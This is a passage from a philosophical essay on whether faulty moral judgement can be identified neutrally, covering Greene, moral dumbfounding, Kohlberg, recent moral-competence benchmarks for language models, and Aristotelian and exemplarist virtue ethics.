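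Ruth and Saul could treat callousness as a fault that makes someone unfit to judge, just as the guests at Jones's dinner treated the enjoyment of humiliation. But it would be odd to conclude that a verdict is mistaken just because callous people favour it. Callous people may also be more willing to switch off a dying patient's ventilator or dismiss an incompetent surgeon, and sometimes that is the right thing to do.

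### Automatic emotion and slow reasoning

Experimenters can sometimes observe a faulty process of moral judgement as it happens. Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read an arbitrary word. Cullity, in *As You Were?* (2006), reports that people hypnotised to respond to the word "often" were more inclined to condemn actions described with it. Some found fault with a blameless student who often chose interesting topics for discussion. Anyone can see that the word had nothing to do with whether the student had acted badly. Researchers have since found that unrelated disgust influences moral judgement less than such experiments suggested. But where it does influence a judgement, both sides of a moral dispute can call that a fault.

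Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, hoped to reach a more ambitious conclusion. He calls a judgement characteristically deontological if people would most naturally defend it by appeal to rights and duties, as Ruth does, and characteristically consequentialist if they would most naturally defend it by weighing harms and benefits impartially, as Saul does. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), he argued that deontological judgements mostly come from quick, automatic emotional reactions, while consequentialist ones depend more on slow, deliberate reasoning. In his view, philosophers such as Kant then supply arguments for judgements they have already reached through emotion. If Greene is right, Ruth may have mistaken an automatic emotional reaction for moral insight.

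The evidence for this account of how people judge is mixed. Greene's team found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered personal harms, such as pushing a man off a bridge, than when they considered throwing a switch. If he is right, people should also become more consequentialist when they have time to think, and less so when they are rushed, tired or distracted. Rehren combined 68 studies of this kind, with 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted, but it was tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations, and narrowly missed statistical significance. After a correction for missing studies, it was −0.02. The effect was a little larger, at 0.11, in studies where researchers had confirmed that their way of encouraging or hindering reflection worked. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people told to reflect condemned pushing the man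 more severely than people who were not.

Emotional activity in the brain would not show that an emotion produced the verdict, either. Cullity mentions a study in which areas associated with emotion became active when people judged "They hung an innocent" to be wrong, but not when they judged "Stones are made of water" to be wrong. He points out that the emotion might cause the moral judgement, the judgement might cause the emotion, or the emotion might partly consist of the judgement. Ruth, for example, may be horrified because she sees that the hanging is unjust. Deciding between these possibilities takes further experiments and some agreement about what counts as an emotion and what counts as a moral judgement.

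Selim Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) argues that even a correct account of the process would not support Greene's conclusion by itself. It would be a bad argument simply to call emotion unreliable and reason reliable, since people often recognise danger or kindness by feeling it. Berker therefore set out a better version, which runs roughly like this:

1. The emotional reactions behind deontological judgements respond to how personal a harm is.
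2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So these reactions respond to something that makes no moral difference.
4. So deontological judgements, unlike consequentialist ones, give us no good reason to believe what they tell us.

A psychologist may establish the first premise by experiment, but the second is a moral claim, which Berker thinks we can assess only by moral reflection. Vavova replies similarly to the evolutionary argument against our horror at pushing. Berker adds that the second premise does not support the comparison in the conclusion, because consequentialist judgements might fail to respond to features that matter morally, such as whether the magistrate is using a man's death as a means. To rule this out, Greene would have to decide which features of a case matter, which would already give him most of a moral theory.

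In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene accepted that he needs moral premises but argued that science can still make an important contribution. People often don't know what their judgements respond to, and an experiment may show that it is something they would be embarrassed to defend. The argument against those judgements then needs only a modest moral premise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, for example, that on a scale where 7 meant extremely bad, people rated pushing a man into the path of a boxcar 5.3 on average, but rated dropping him through a trapdoor by pulling a lever only 4.5. Few people would say that killing a man is much better if it is done with a lever. Non-philosophers who had judged the pushing were also more likely than those who had judged the trapdoor to endorse the doctrine of double effect (60% against 50%), although the doctrine treats the two acts alike.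 They seem to have used a respectable principle to explain a reaction that came partly from physical contact.

This is a good answer to Berker's suggestion that the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument, and it gives people who condemn pushing a reason to check what they are reacting to. But it is not much of a problem for Ruth. The magistrate only signs a paper, and an executioner kills the scapegoat, so Ruth's verdict cannot depend on the magistrate's pushing anyone. Participants also still rated dropping a man through a trapdoor worse than diverting the boxcar, at 4.5 against 3.7, so physical contact does not explain the whole difference. To discredit the rest of the difference, Greene would need to assume that using a death as a means makes no moral difference, which Ruth would reject.

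Greene's other answer relies less on assumptions about which features matter morally. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are efficient for ordinary pictures, and a manual mode, which is slower but more flexible. Automatic moral reactions can be trustworthy when genes, culture or experience have had a chance to shape them by trial and error. When a problem is new to us in all three respects, Greene says it would take a "cognitive miracle" for these reactions to be right. He thinks we should then rely more on deliberate reasoning, and that such reasoning tends to favour consequentialism.

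Ruth can accept the advice about new problems, but she may doubt that a mob demanding a victim is one. Societies have much experience of courts that condemn innocent people to keep the peace, and that experience may have shaped her horror. Saul can answer that no society has experience of a magistrate who knows for certain that the trick will work and that nobody will find out. They might reach some agreement about this by studying history, but that would not decide the case. Slow reasoning has to start from premises, and Ruth and Saul can each reason carefully from premises that the other rejects, as Smith's Shinger and Shcanlon do.

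Greene also needs a view of what moral reactions should achieve before he can say that trial and error has trained them well, since favouritism towards one's own group may have been useful too.

### Judgements without reasons

One might avoid these difficulties by looking for people who cannot defend their verdicts at all. In *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), an influential but never formally published study, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said that it was wrong. Many mentioned the risk of having a disabled child or the damage to the siblings' relationship, and an interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Some eventually admitted that they could not explain why it was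 wrong but still said that it was. Haidt called them morally dumbfounded and took such cases to show that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, asked people what they believed about the story. Many did not accept that the siblings could have sex without risking harm, whatever the story said. People can reasonably doubt an author's assurance about how two people would feel for the rest of their lives. And even if everything turned out well, the siblings took a chance. Peter Railton compared them to a brother and sister who play Russian roulette and enjoy the thrill, which was a stupid thing to do even though neither was hurt.

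Many of Royzman's participants also thought that incest was wrong whether or not it harmed anyone. When the researchers counted this belief and the doubts about harm as reasons, hardly anyone remained dumbfounded. McHugh and colleagues have since argued that this method credits people with reasons too readily. In a 2020 study, they found that people who endorsed such a principle when an experimenter offered it often did not mention it unprompted, or did not apply it consistently. In several further experiments, including some outside Western countries, the same team found people who admitted to having no reasons. So some people probably condemn Julie and Mark without having a reason in mind, though the original interviews do not show how many.

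The interviewer could dismiss "because they are brother and sister" as a reason only by assuming that an act must harm someone to be wrong. A person who accepts that assumption and still condemns the siblings needs to explain why. Someone who rejects it has given a reason, even if it is a bad one, and may have no further reason to give. An interviewer could put Ruth in the same position by stipulating that nobody will ever discover the trick, that the courts will keep everyone's trust and that the scapegoat has no family, and then asking her what is wrong with executing him. She would say that he is innocent. If the interviewer told her that this was not a harm and asked again, she would soon have nothing to add. Saul would also run out of reasons if someone asked him why five deaths are worse than one and refused to accept "there are more of them" as an answer.

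## Tests that try to score moral competence

An interviewer who won't accept "he is innocent" as a reason has already decided what counts as a good reason. Anyone who scores moral competence has to make a similar decision and write it into a scoring manual, where others can examine it.

### The comparison with grammar

Psychologists and philosophers borrowed the word "competence" partly from linguistics. Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, her underlying knowledge of her language, from her performance, how she uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. For example, a tired English speaker may lose track of her sentence even though she still knows English.

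Rawls compared the study of moral judgement with logic in 1951, and with grammar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Native speakers can tell which sentences are well formed without being able to state the rules they follow, and a linguist looks for principles that would produce the same judgements. Rawls thought a philosopher could describe people's sense of justice in a similar way. John Mikhail developed the comparison in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). He proposed that people unconsciously analyse an act into its aims, means and side effects, and then apply rules to that analysis. This would explain why most people accept diverting a tram but not pushing a man in front of it, although few can explain the difference.

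R. M. Hare objected to the comparison in a 1973 review of Rawls's book. A linguist who accurately describes the competence of English speakers has also described correct English, because what competent speakers accept determines what is correct, whereas what people accept does not determine what is right. When English speakers stopped saying "thou", the rules of English changed, but earlier speakers had not been mistaken. Societies that once accepted slavery and torture now prohibit both, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development* notes, and most of us think the people who accepted them were wrong.

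Mikhail could reply that he is describing how people judge, not claiming that they judge correctly. That would keep his theory neutral, but it would give Ruth no way to fault Saul. A linguist who found that two people followed different rules would conclude that they spoke different dialects.

Howard Gardner, the psychologist who proposed that people have several separate intelligences, declined to add a moral one in *Intelligence Reframed* (1999). He thought of an intelligence as an ability that people can put to good or bad use. Goethe and Goebbels, for example, both used German with great skill. Calling someone morally intelligent expresses approval of how they use their abilities, and Gardner did not want a scientific list of abilities to depend on such approval. He could measure how well a person reads other people's feelings, but a torturer might do very well on that test.

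### Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought he could score moral judgement without marking anyone's verdicts. He asked people about dilemmas, the best known of which concerns a man called Heinz. Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist is charging ten times what it costs him to make the drug that might save her. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to wait for the rest. Should Heinz steal the drug? Kohlberg gave no marks for "yes" or "no". He classified the reasons people gave into six stages, according to what they appealed to:

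1. Avoiding punishment and obeying authority.
2. Serving one's own interests and making fair exchanges.
3. Being a good person in the eyes of others and caring for those close to one.
4. Upholding the law and the social order.
5. Respecting the social contract, basic rights and the general welfare.
6. Following universal principles of justice that respect the dignity of every person.

One child might say that Heinz should not steal because he would go to prison, and another might say that he should steal because people would blame him if his wife died. Both children worry about getting into trouble, so Kohlberg could place them at the same stage. He described this as scoring the structure of their reasoning rather than its content. He also claimed that people everywhere go through the stages in the same order and that the later stages are morally better.

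Kohlberg's scale could be the neutral test Ruth and Saul need if the structure of moral reasoning were separate from its content. But suppose Saul defends framing a man by appeal to the general welfare, and Ruth condemns it because it treats the man as a mere tool. Saul's reason resembles stage five and Ruth's resembles stage six, so a scorer who followed the stage descriptions might rank Ruth above Saul. The scorer would then be ranking respect for persons above welfare, which Saul disputes.

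Kohlberg defended this ranking philosophically in *From Is to Ought* (1971). He argued that principles at the highest stage, stage six, are ones a person could accept from anybody's position in a dispute. He also expected people who reasoned this way to agree, for example that Heinz should steal the drug. At this stage, the structure of people's reasoning was therefore supposed to determine its content. But he found so few people at stage six that he later stopped scoring it separately, which leaves little evidence that people naturally develop towards it.

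Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had mistaken a different moral outlook for a less mature one. He had based his stages largely on a long study of boys. Gilligan described two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake says that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy worries that Heinz might go to prison and leave his wife with nobody to care for her, and thinks the couple should talk it over and find another way to pay. By Kohlberg's standards, Amy's answers seem about a stage lower than Jake's. Gilligan thought that Jake saw a conflict between life and property, while Amy was concerned with keeping relationships intact.

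Lawrence Walker reviewed the research in 1984 and found that men and women usually scored about the same, so Gilligan's suggestion that the scale marks women down has weak support. But her moral criticism doesn't depend on it, because even if men and women scored identically, Kohlberg would still have had to justify ranking concern for relationships below concern for rights.

### Answering as someone else

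In *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation* (1983), Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone checked what such scores measure. They used the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest had developed from Kohlberg's theory. People taking it read a dilemma such as Heinz's, then rate and rank a list of considerations by importance. The more weight they give to considerations from the highest stages, the higher their score for principled reasoning.

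Emler and his colleagues gave the test to students who described themselves as left-wing, moderate or right-wing. Each student took it twice, once as themselves and once as someone with a different political outlook, such as a radical or a conservative. When the students answered as themselves, the left-wing students scored higher than the others. But right-wing and moderate students raised their scores when they answered as radicals.

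On Kohlberg's theory, people score low because they have not yet developed the more advanced way of thinking. If so, they should not be able to acquire it a few minutes later by imitating a radical, just as a man with red-green colour blindness can't read the numeral on a test plate by pretending to have normal vision. Emler and his colleagues concluded that their lower-scoring students understood principled reasons but preferred others that expressed their own political identity.

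Rest and other defenders of the test replied that imitating a radical is a different task from making a moral judgement. A student who answers as a radical sets aside her own view and picks whatever sounds radical to her, so her new score doesn't measure her moral development. They also pointed out that people's scores tend to rise as they become more educated and still predict other things about them after researchers allow for their politics. In an earlier experiment, people who tried to fake high scores had mostly failed.

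These replies make it unlikely that the test measures only politics, but they do not explain why radical-sounding considerations so often score high. Scores also rise with education, but this supports the test only if we already think that education improves moral judgement rather than just making people readier to talk about rights. A conservative who thinks that universities teach bad morals would also expect scores to rise with education.

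### Language models and morally relevant reasons

Researchers now face similar problems when they test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, which probably includes the standard moral dilemmas and what philosophers have written about them. A model that answers well may therefore be doing little more than repeating that text.

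In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues proposed a roadmap for testing moral competence in these models. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they start from Chomsky's distinction between performance and competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service that interviewed co-author Joshua May, they say a model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and is competent if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations. They recommend asking unfamiliar questions in several wordings and formats, because models sometimes give opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. They would also vary both relevant and irrelevant details of a case to see which change the answer.

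To mark such a test, an examiner needs to know which considerations are morally relevant. This is easy in the paper's examples. A lie to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a birthday party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. In the magistrate's case, however, Saul says it doesn't matter who does the killing, and Ruth says it does. An examiner who varied this detail would have to side with one of them before she could say whether the model should change its answer.

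Haas and colleagues acknowledge that moral views differ, which they call the problem of pluralism. According to UAB Reporter, they suggest that researchers around the world may need to develop separate tests for separate cultures. They also argue that a model with many users should be able to work with several sets of moral commitments in parallel. That may be sensible for a product used in many countries. But if American examiners marked the framing wrong and Chinese examiners marked it right, a model could pass both tests by giving each group its preferred answer. This would not help Ruth and Saul find out whose judgement is faulty.

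Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish testing whether a model can predict how a given population will answer a moral question from testing whether it can apply a moral theory to a case and give a valid justification for the verdict. A model could do either without the other. An examiner can mark both without deciding which theory is true, just as a scholar can tell whether someone has applied Roman law correctly without endorsing it. If one person got full marks for applying utilitarianism and another for applying Kant's ethics, the marks would not show which theory to believe.

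### Who does the marking

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing tests for focusing on whether models match human judgements. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the reasoning behind a judgement instead. They asked six models and a group of ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 other members of the public compared pairs of answers and judged which was better on each of these five points.

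In the first experiment, which used twelve published cases, every model did at least as well as the human answers on every point. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features. The researchers' estimate implies that the public would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. The second experiment used 586 new assessors and twelve new cases that contained irrelevant details. Three models did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features. The assessors would prefer the answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest of them, only about 41% of the time. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

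The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, who did no better than ordinary people on any of the five points. The philosophers may have been no better, which would fit the experiments on framing, or they may have been better and the assessors couldn't tell, since we have no independent check on moral expertise. The researchers had also chosen the best human answer to each case, partly by how persuasive its justifications were, so the ordinary people in the comparison were probably above average.

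The assessors often disagreed with each other as well. On average, about 73% of those who compared the same two answers on the same point agreed on the winner. Because so few people judged each pair, random choices would have produced agreement of a little over 60%. Even unanimous agreement would have shown only which moral reasoning the public finds convincing, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have preferred some answers for their style.

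One alternative is to have experts write a marking scheme for each case. For MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, professional philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should include. Leading models' answers covered only about 60% to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that the schemes were partly to blame for the low scores. When they asked three leading models to write marking schemes, the models included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, along with many that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% of the philosophers' schemes broke the benchmark's own rule that schemes should be general. They reported that rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

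A score that can rise by 18 points when someone edits the marking scheme is not a very stable measure of competence. The result also does not show that the new scores are right. A longer list of considerations is not necessarily better, and in the magistrate's case Ruth and Saul could write identical lists and still disagree about how much each item should count.

Zhu and Lazar used another language model to decide which points each answer contained. This is much cheaper than paying people. But in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out a bootstrapping problem with using models to judge moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out what matters morally in a situation. We could trust a model to judge this ability in others only if we knew that it had the ability, which is what we are trying to find out. They compare this to "having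 the students mark each other's homework". Ruth had the same problem when she wanted to use her conscience to show that her conscience works.

Their solution is to compare each model with itself. They generated 1,000 short moral cases and asked eight models to list the relevant features of each, first without distractions and then with additions such as an unrelated emotional story, extra details or an old conversation about something else. A program then measured how similar in meaning the two lists were. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the similarity stayed above the researchers' threshold for stability. They conclude that models are better at this than recent work, including their own earlier study, had suggested.

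The researchers can run this comparison without judging the quality of any answer, but they still make moral assumptions in setting it up. They have to decide that the material added to the cases is irrelevant, and two experts checked a sample of it. They also rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on plain cases. Without that evidence, stability would prove very little, because the mob's ringleader would also consistently notice which group a victim belonged to, however many distractions were added.

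### Scoring structure before content

Other researchers have tried to find requirements so basic that any competent judge must meet them, whatever their moral views. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested for transitivity, the rule that someone who thinks A is at least as wrong as B, and B is at least as wrong as C, should also think A is at least as wrong as C. No ranking fits the answers of someone who breaks this rule, so that person cannot be choosing by how wrong the acts are.

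They took seven moral principles, such as caring for people's bodies, being fair and being loyal, and found short descriptions of acts that violate each one. They then asked five models which of two violations was worse, covering all 21 pairs of principles. They tested each pair in both orders at six levels of severity, which gave twelve sets of choices for each model and 60 in total. For each choice, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option instead of collecting repeated answers.

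In 36 of the 60 sets, the options a model favoured fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Random choices would do this only about once in 400 sets, so the models were not guessing. But only eight sets had a probability of at least 90% for the higher-ranked violation in every pair. The researchers also tested whether a model might be drawing on several rankings at different times, but this fitted just 13 sets. Swapping the order of the options changed the results in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, usually by producing a different ranking.

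When the researchers averaged each model's choices, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible set of priorities, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the sets it came from, so studies that report only averages may mislead. The researchers had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the models might do better with it on.

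Wasson and colleagues describe transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of competence, and they do not say which ranking a model should have. Passing the test shows little by itself. Suppose a judge thinks that comforting a frightened child is worse than ignoring him, that ignoring him is worse than torturing him, and that comforting him is worse than torturing him. If we give comforting a wrongness of 3, ignoring 2 and torturing 1, we can predict every answer the judge gives. If he always gives these answers, he passes the test at the 90% level and at any stricter level.

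Reversing a transitive ranking produces another transitive ranking. A saint and a person with exactly the opposite values would therefore get the same score, and Street's coherent Caligula would score higher than any of the five models.

Some philosophers also reject transitivity itself. Larry Temkin argues in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that "worse than" may not be transitive. A year of agony seems less bad than a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer, and that pain seems less bad than a still milder one that lasts longer again. After enough steps, the pain is a faint ache that lasts for an enormous time, yet many people think the year of agony is worse than the ache. Most philosophers would give up one of these judgements rather than transitivity, but an examiner who marks Temkin down for keeping them all takes a side in a dispute about value.

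Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose four conditions:

- **Stability:** rewording a case should not change the decision.
- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, the decision may change once but should not swing back and forth.
- **Decisiveness:** the model should not decide one way half the time and the other way the other half.
- **Pareto viability:** the model should not choose an option when everyone affected prefers another one and the relevant authorities permit it.

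They scored nine models on each condition in three invented workplaces. In one, a model monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak and has to decide whether to intervene before the lawyers finish their review. In another, a customer asks a finance company's assistant how the company uses her data, and the assistant has to decide whether to tell her or just send her a link to the policy. The researchers combined the four scores so that a zero on any one made the total zero.

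No model met all four conditions in all three workplaces. At one level of stakes, rewording the case changed how often a model chose an action by 99 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 had nearly equal total scores on the customer data case (0.81 and 0.80), although Claude nearly always disclosed the information and Kimi usually withheld it. The researchers count this as a success because they wanted to reward consistent policies without deciding which policy was right.

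They describe Pareto viability as the only condition that commits them to a moral view. But stability also needs a modest moral assumption, as the framing experiments did. To test monotonicity, someone must rank the cases by how much is at stake.

Monotonicity also allows a decision to change in either direction. A model that became less willing to stop the leak as the poison got closer to a school would still get full marks for monotonicity. Caligula could satisfy stability, monotonicity and decisiveness by always choosing whatever caused the most suffering. He would fail only on Pareto viability, because he would choose that option even when everyone affected preferred another. But Pareto viability can't distinguish Ruth from Saul, because the scapegoat and the hostages will never prefer the same option.

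## Identifying good judges from within a moral outlook

A test of moral judgement that Caligula can almost pass is too lenient, and making it stricter would require assuming more about morality. Some philosophers accept this and deny that it is a defect. They hold that people can recognise good moral judgement only by using their own, just as McDowell thought we can recognise a good sense of humour only by using ours. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle.

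### Aristotle's person of practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines a virtue of character as a settled disposition to choose a mean between too much and too little. A good-tempered man, for example, gets angry only with the right people, for the right reasons and to the right degree. The right degree is whatever a person with practical wisdom would choose after reasoning about the situation, since no formula fixes it. Aristotle compares such a person to someone in good health, whose sense of taste we trust over a feverish patient's, and calls the good person a kind of measure of what is truly fine and pleasant.

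Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about how to live. Aristotle distinguished it from cleverness, which finds effective means to any goal, good or bad. A practically wise person also has good goals, and Aristotle thought that nobody could have these without the virtues. His account therefore seems to combine two claims:

1. An act is right if and only if a practically wise person would do it in the circumstances.
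2. A person is practically wise if and only if they reliably recognise right acts and do them.

Together, these imply that an act is right if and only if someone who reliably does right acts would do it. Ruth and Saul can both agree with that, and the magistrate learns nothing from it.

Aristotle also pointed out that someone can do a just act by accident or on another person's instructions. A just person knows what he is doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a firm character. But Ruth and Saul could both meet these conditions, which describe how a person acts rather than which acts are right. Aristotle gave the Athenian statesman Pericles as an example of practical wisdom, saying that he could see what was good for himself and for other people. This example might have satisfied students with the good upbringing Aristotle required, but it would not satisfy someone who thought Pericles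 had led Athens into a disastrous war.

### Defining the virtues by human flourishing

Rosalind Hursthouse tried to break the circle in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She kept a version of the first claim, that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. But she defined a virtue as a character trait that a human being needs to flourish, or live well. This definition doesn't mention right acts. If we could discover which traits people need to flourish, we could identify virtuous people by those traits and ask them about the magistrate.

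Hursthouse began with other social animals. A wolf that eats its share of the kill without joining the hunt is defective, and a zoologist can say so without believing that wolves have duties. Hursthouse judged an animal's traits by how well they serve its survival, the continuation of its species, its characteristic pleasures and freedom from pain, and the working of its group. Unlike Millikan, she didn't need to know why a trait evolved, only what it contributes to the animals' lives. She thought people could defend honesty and charity in a similar way.

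Unlike wolves, however, people can ask whether to go on living as they do. Hursthouse therefore described our characteristic way of life as a rational one, meaning any way that we can rightly see as good. The word "rightly" makes this an evaluation, so a zoologist could not apply this standard to people without taking a view about how they should live. Hursthouse accepted this and denied that anyone could validate the virtues from a neutral position. She borrowed Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to repair their ship at sea, replacing one plank while standing on the others.

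*Exemplarist Moral Theory* (Birondo 2017), a review of a book by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, describes a disagreement among present-day Aristotelians. Some think that we can recognise flourishing without sharing a virtuous person's outlook, and that virtue is good partly because it helps people flourish. Others, including Birondo, think only someone with roughly the right outlook can tell which lives are going well.

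Suppose flourishing means health, friendship and contentment. A psychologist could measure these without assuming much about morality, and she might find that kind and honest people have more of them. But hardly anyone faces a mob demanding a victim, so whether a person would frame someone to appease it would probably make no measurable difference to how that person's life goes. The psychologist might also find that a little ruthlessness makes people more content, but few of us would then call ruthlessness a virtue.

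If flourishing includes living as one should, Ruth can say that a magistrate who has hanged an innocent man has not lived well, even if his conscience never troubles him. Saul can say the same of a magistrate who let five people die to keep himself free of guilt. They could agree about every ordinary misfortune in both men's lives and still disagree about which man flourished.

### Pointing at good people

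Zagzebski starts from good people instead of from a theory of what makes them good, an approach modelled on how words like "water" refer. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew its composition. Aristotle thought it was an element, but he was referring to the same stuff that we are. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained this by proposing that "water" means, roughly, whatever is the same liquid as *that*, said while pointing to a sample from a lake. What the sample is made of then determines what the word refers to, even if every speaker is wrong about it. Not every speaker needs to be able to recognise a sample. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still refer to elms because other people could tell them apart.

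*Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (Zagzebski 2010) suggests that "good person" works in a similar way. Good people are people like *that*, said while pointing to exemplars such as Confucius or Francis of Assisi. We pick them out by admiration, without first describing what makes them good. The admiration must survive reflection and other people's criticism, since you may stop admiring a generous donor when you learn that he gave only to get his name on a building. Zagzebski then defines a virtue as a trait we admire in such people, and a right act as the one they would take to be most favoured by the balance of reasons. This would break Aristotle's circle, because we could find the wise person by a feeling rather than by checking which acts are right.

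We can then investigate exemplars to learn what makes them good, as chemists investigated water. Zagzebski would use biographies, stories, psychological studies and even brain scans. She cites research by Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig suggesting that there are three types of exemplar: the just, the brave and the caring. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, Zagzebski (2013) admits that exemplars might turn out to have nothing important in common, in which case "good person" would be more like "tasty drink" than "water".

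One of Zagzebski's own exemplars shows how this investigation differs from chemistry. Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector and former thief, hid Jews in the sewers of a Polish city under Nazi occupation and risked his life to bring them food. Birondo points out that he started helping only because they paid him, apparently hoped to atone for his past crimes, and proudly called the survivors "my Jews" when they came out. A historian can establish all of this, but not which of Socha's traits made him good. Zagzebski concedes that observation can't decide which properties are deep and important. Chemists could pick out water's composition because it explains how water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Socha's wish for payment also explains his behaviour, at least at the beginning, but we don't count it as part of his goodness because we don't admire it. *The circularity of moral exemplarity* makes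 the related objection that Zagzebski's method of identifying exemplars by pointing is circular, because it depends on descriptions she has already presupposed.

Kant had objected to this approach long before. In a passage that Stueber (2023) quotes in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, he wrote that we must judge any example, even Christ, by moral principles before we can use it as a model. Zagzebski would answer that we don't judge people before admiring them, because admiring someone is how we come to see him as admirable. This may well be true of how admiration feels, but as Stueber observes, people also admire athletes, scholars and the rich. Zagzebski counts only acquired excellences, not natural talents such as perfect teeth. That still includes a great violinist's technique, and we seem to need some idea of moral goodness to know that his playing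 doesn't make him a good man.

### When communities admire opposite people

Admiration also depends on where people grow up. Kotsonis (2020), in *On the limitations of moral exemplarism*, points out that classical Athenians could admire a man who owned slaves, and that most Germans under the Nazis admired Hitler. Zagzebski hypothesizes that a conscientious Nazi could have discovered his mistake by comparing Hitler with other people he admired, and his own reaction with the reactions of people he trusted. Stueber doubts this because people tend to trust their own group, so a Nazi would have consulted other Nazis.

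In 2010, Zagzebski allowed that a whole community could be radically wrong about whom to admire. Nobody can make this kind of mistake about water, because there is nothing to get right when we first point to a liquid and name it. If admiration can be right or wrong, goodness doesn't depend simply on whom we point to, and a community needs some way to tell whether its admiration is accurate.

By 2013 Zagzebski had moved closer to the comparison with water and thought that we could not be mistaken about most exemplars. She imagined one group that uses "good person" for brutal, greedy and envious people, and another that uses it for compassionate and generous ones. She compared them with the inhabitants of Putnam's Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different composition. When people there say "water", they mean their own liquid, so they aren't disagreeing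 with us. Zagzebski said that her two groups do disagree, but about what "good" means. It is hard to see how they could then contradict each other about whom to imitate. Brandt's relativism faced the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Stevenson thought that people could still disagree in their attitudes, but neither group would then have shown that the other was mistaken.

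Ruth and Saul can have this problem without a brutal community. Suppose Ruth points to Socrates. In Plato's *Apology*, he recalls that the Thirty, who had seized power in Athens, ordered him and four others to fetch Leon of Salamis for execution. The others obeyed, but Socrates thought the order unjust and went home, knowing he might be killed for it. Saul points to Harry Truman, whom Birondo mentions as a disputed hero. Saul admires Truman for accepting responsibility for the atomic bombings in the belief that an invasion of Japan would kill even more people.

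On Zagzebski's definition, Ruth should ask what someone like Socrates would do as the magistrate, and he would presumably refuse to order the framing. Saul should ask what someone like Truman would do, who might well order it. Each then reflects, Saul by reading historians who argue that Japan was close to surrender, and Ruth by reading historians who disagree. If Saul decided that Truman had known the bombs were unnecessary, he would stop admiring him, without needing a principle about killing the innocent. But he might then point to another official, real or fictional, who was right about the facts. Ruth would not admire that official either, because she objects to killing innocent people even when it does save lives.

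Ruth and Saul may do better with an exemplar they share. Saul also admires Socrates, so Ruth can use Socrates' example much as she would use a shared premise. But Saul admires Socrates for his courage in defying tyrants, and Saul notices that arresting Leon would have saved nobody. To know whether Socrates would have arrested Leon to save five people, they would have to decide which of Socrates' traits made him good. Ruth would name his refusal to take part in injustice, while Saul would name his willingness to risk his own life.

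### MacIntyre on rival traditions

Alasdair MacIntyre thought that disputes like this persist partly because people expect to settle them from a neutral standpoint. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) he argued that standards of reasoning belong to traditions, meaning long-running arguments among people who share certain texts, practices and problems. In a passage quoted by Mars Hill Audio, he held that these standards emerge from a tradition's history, and that people vindicate them by showing how they remedy the defects of earlier ones. On his account, there is no standard outside every tradition by which to rank them all.

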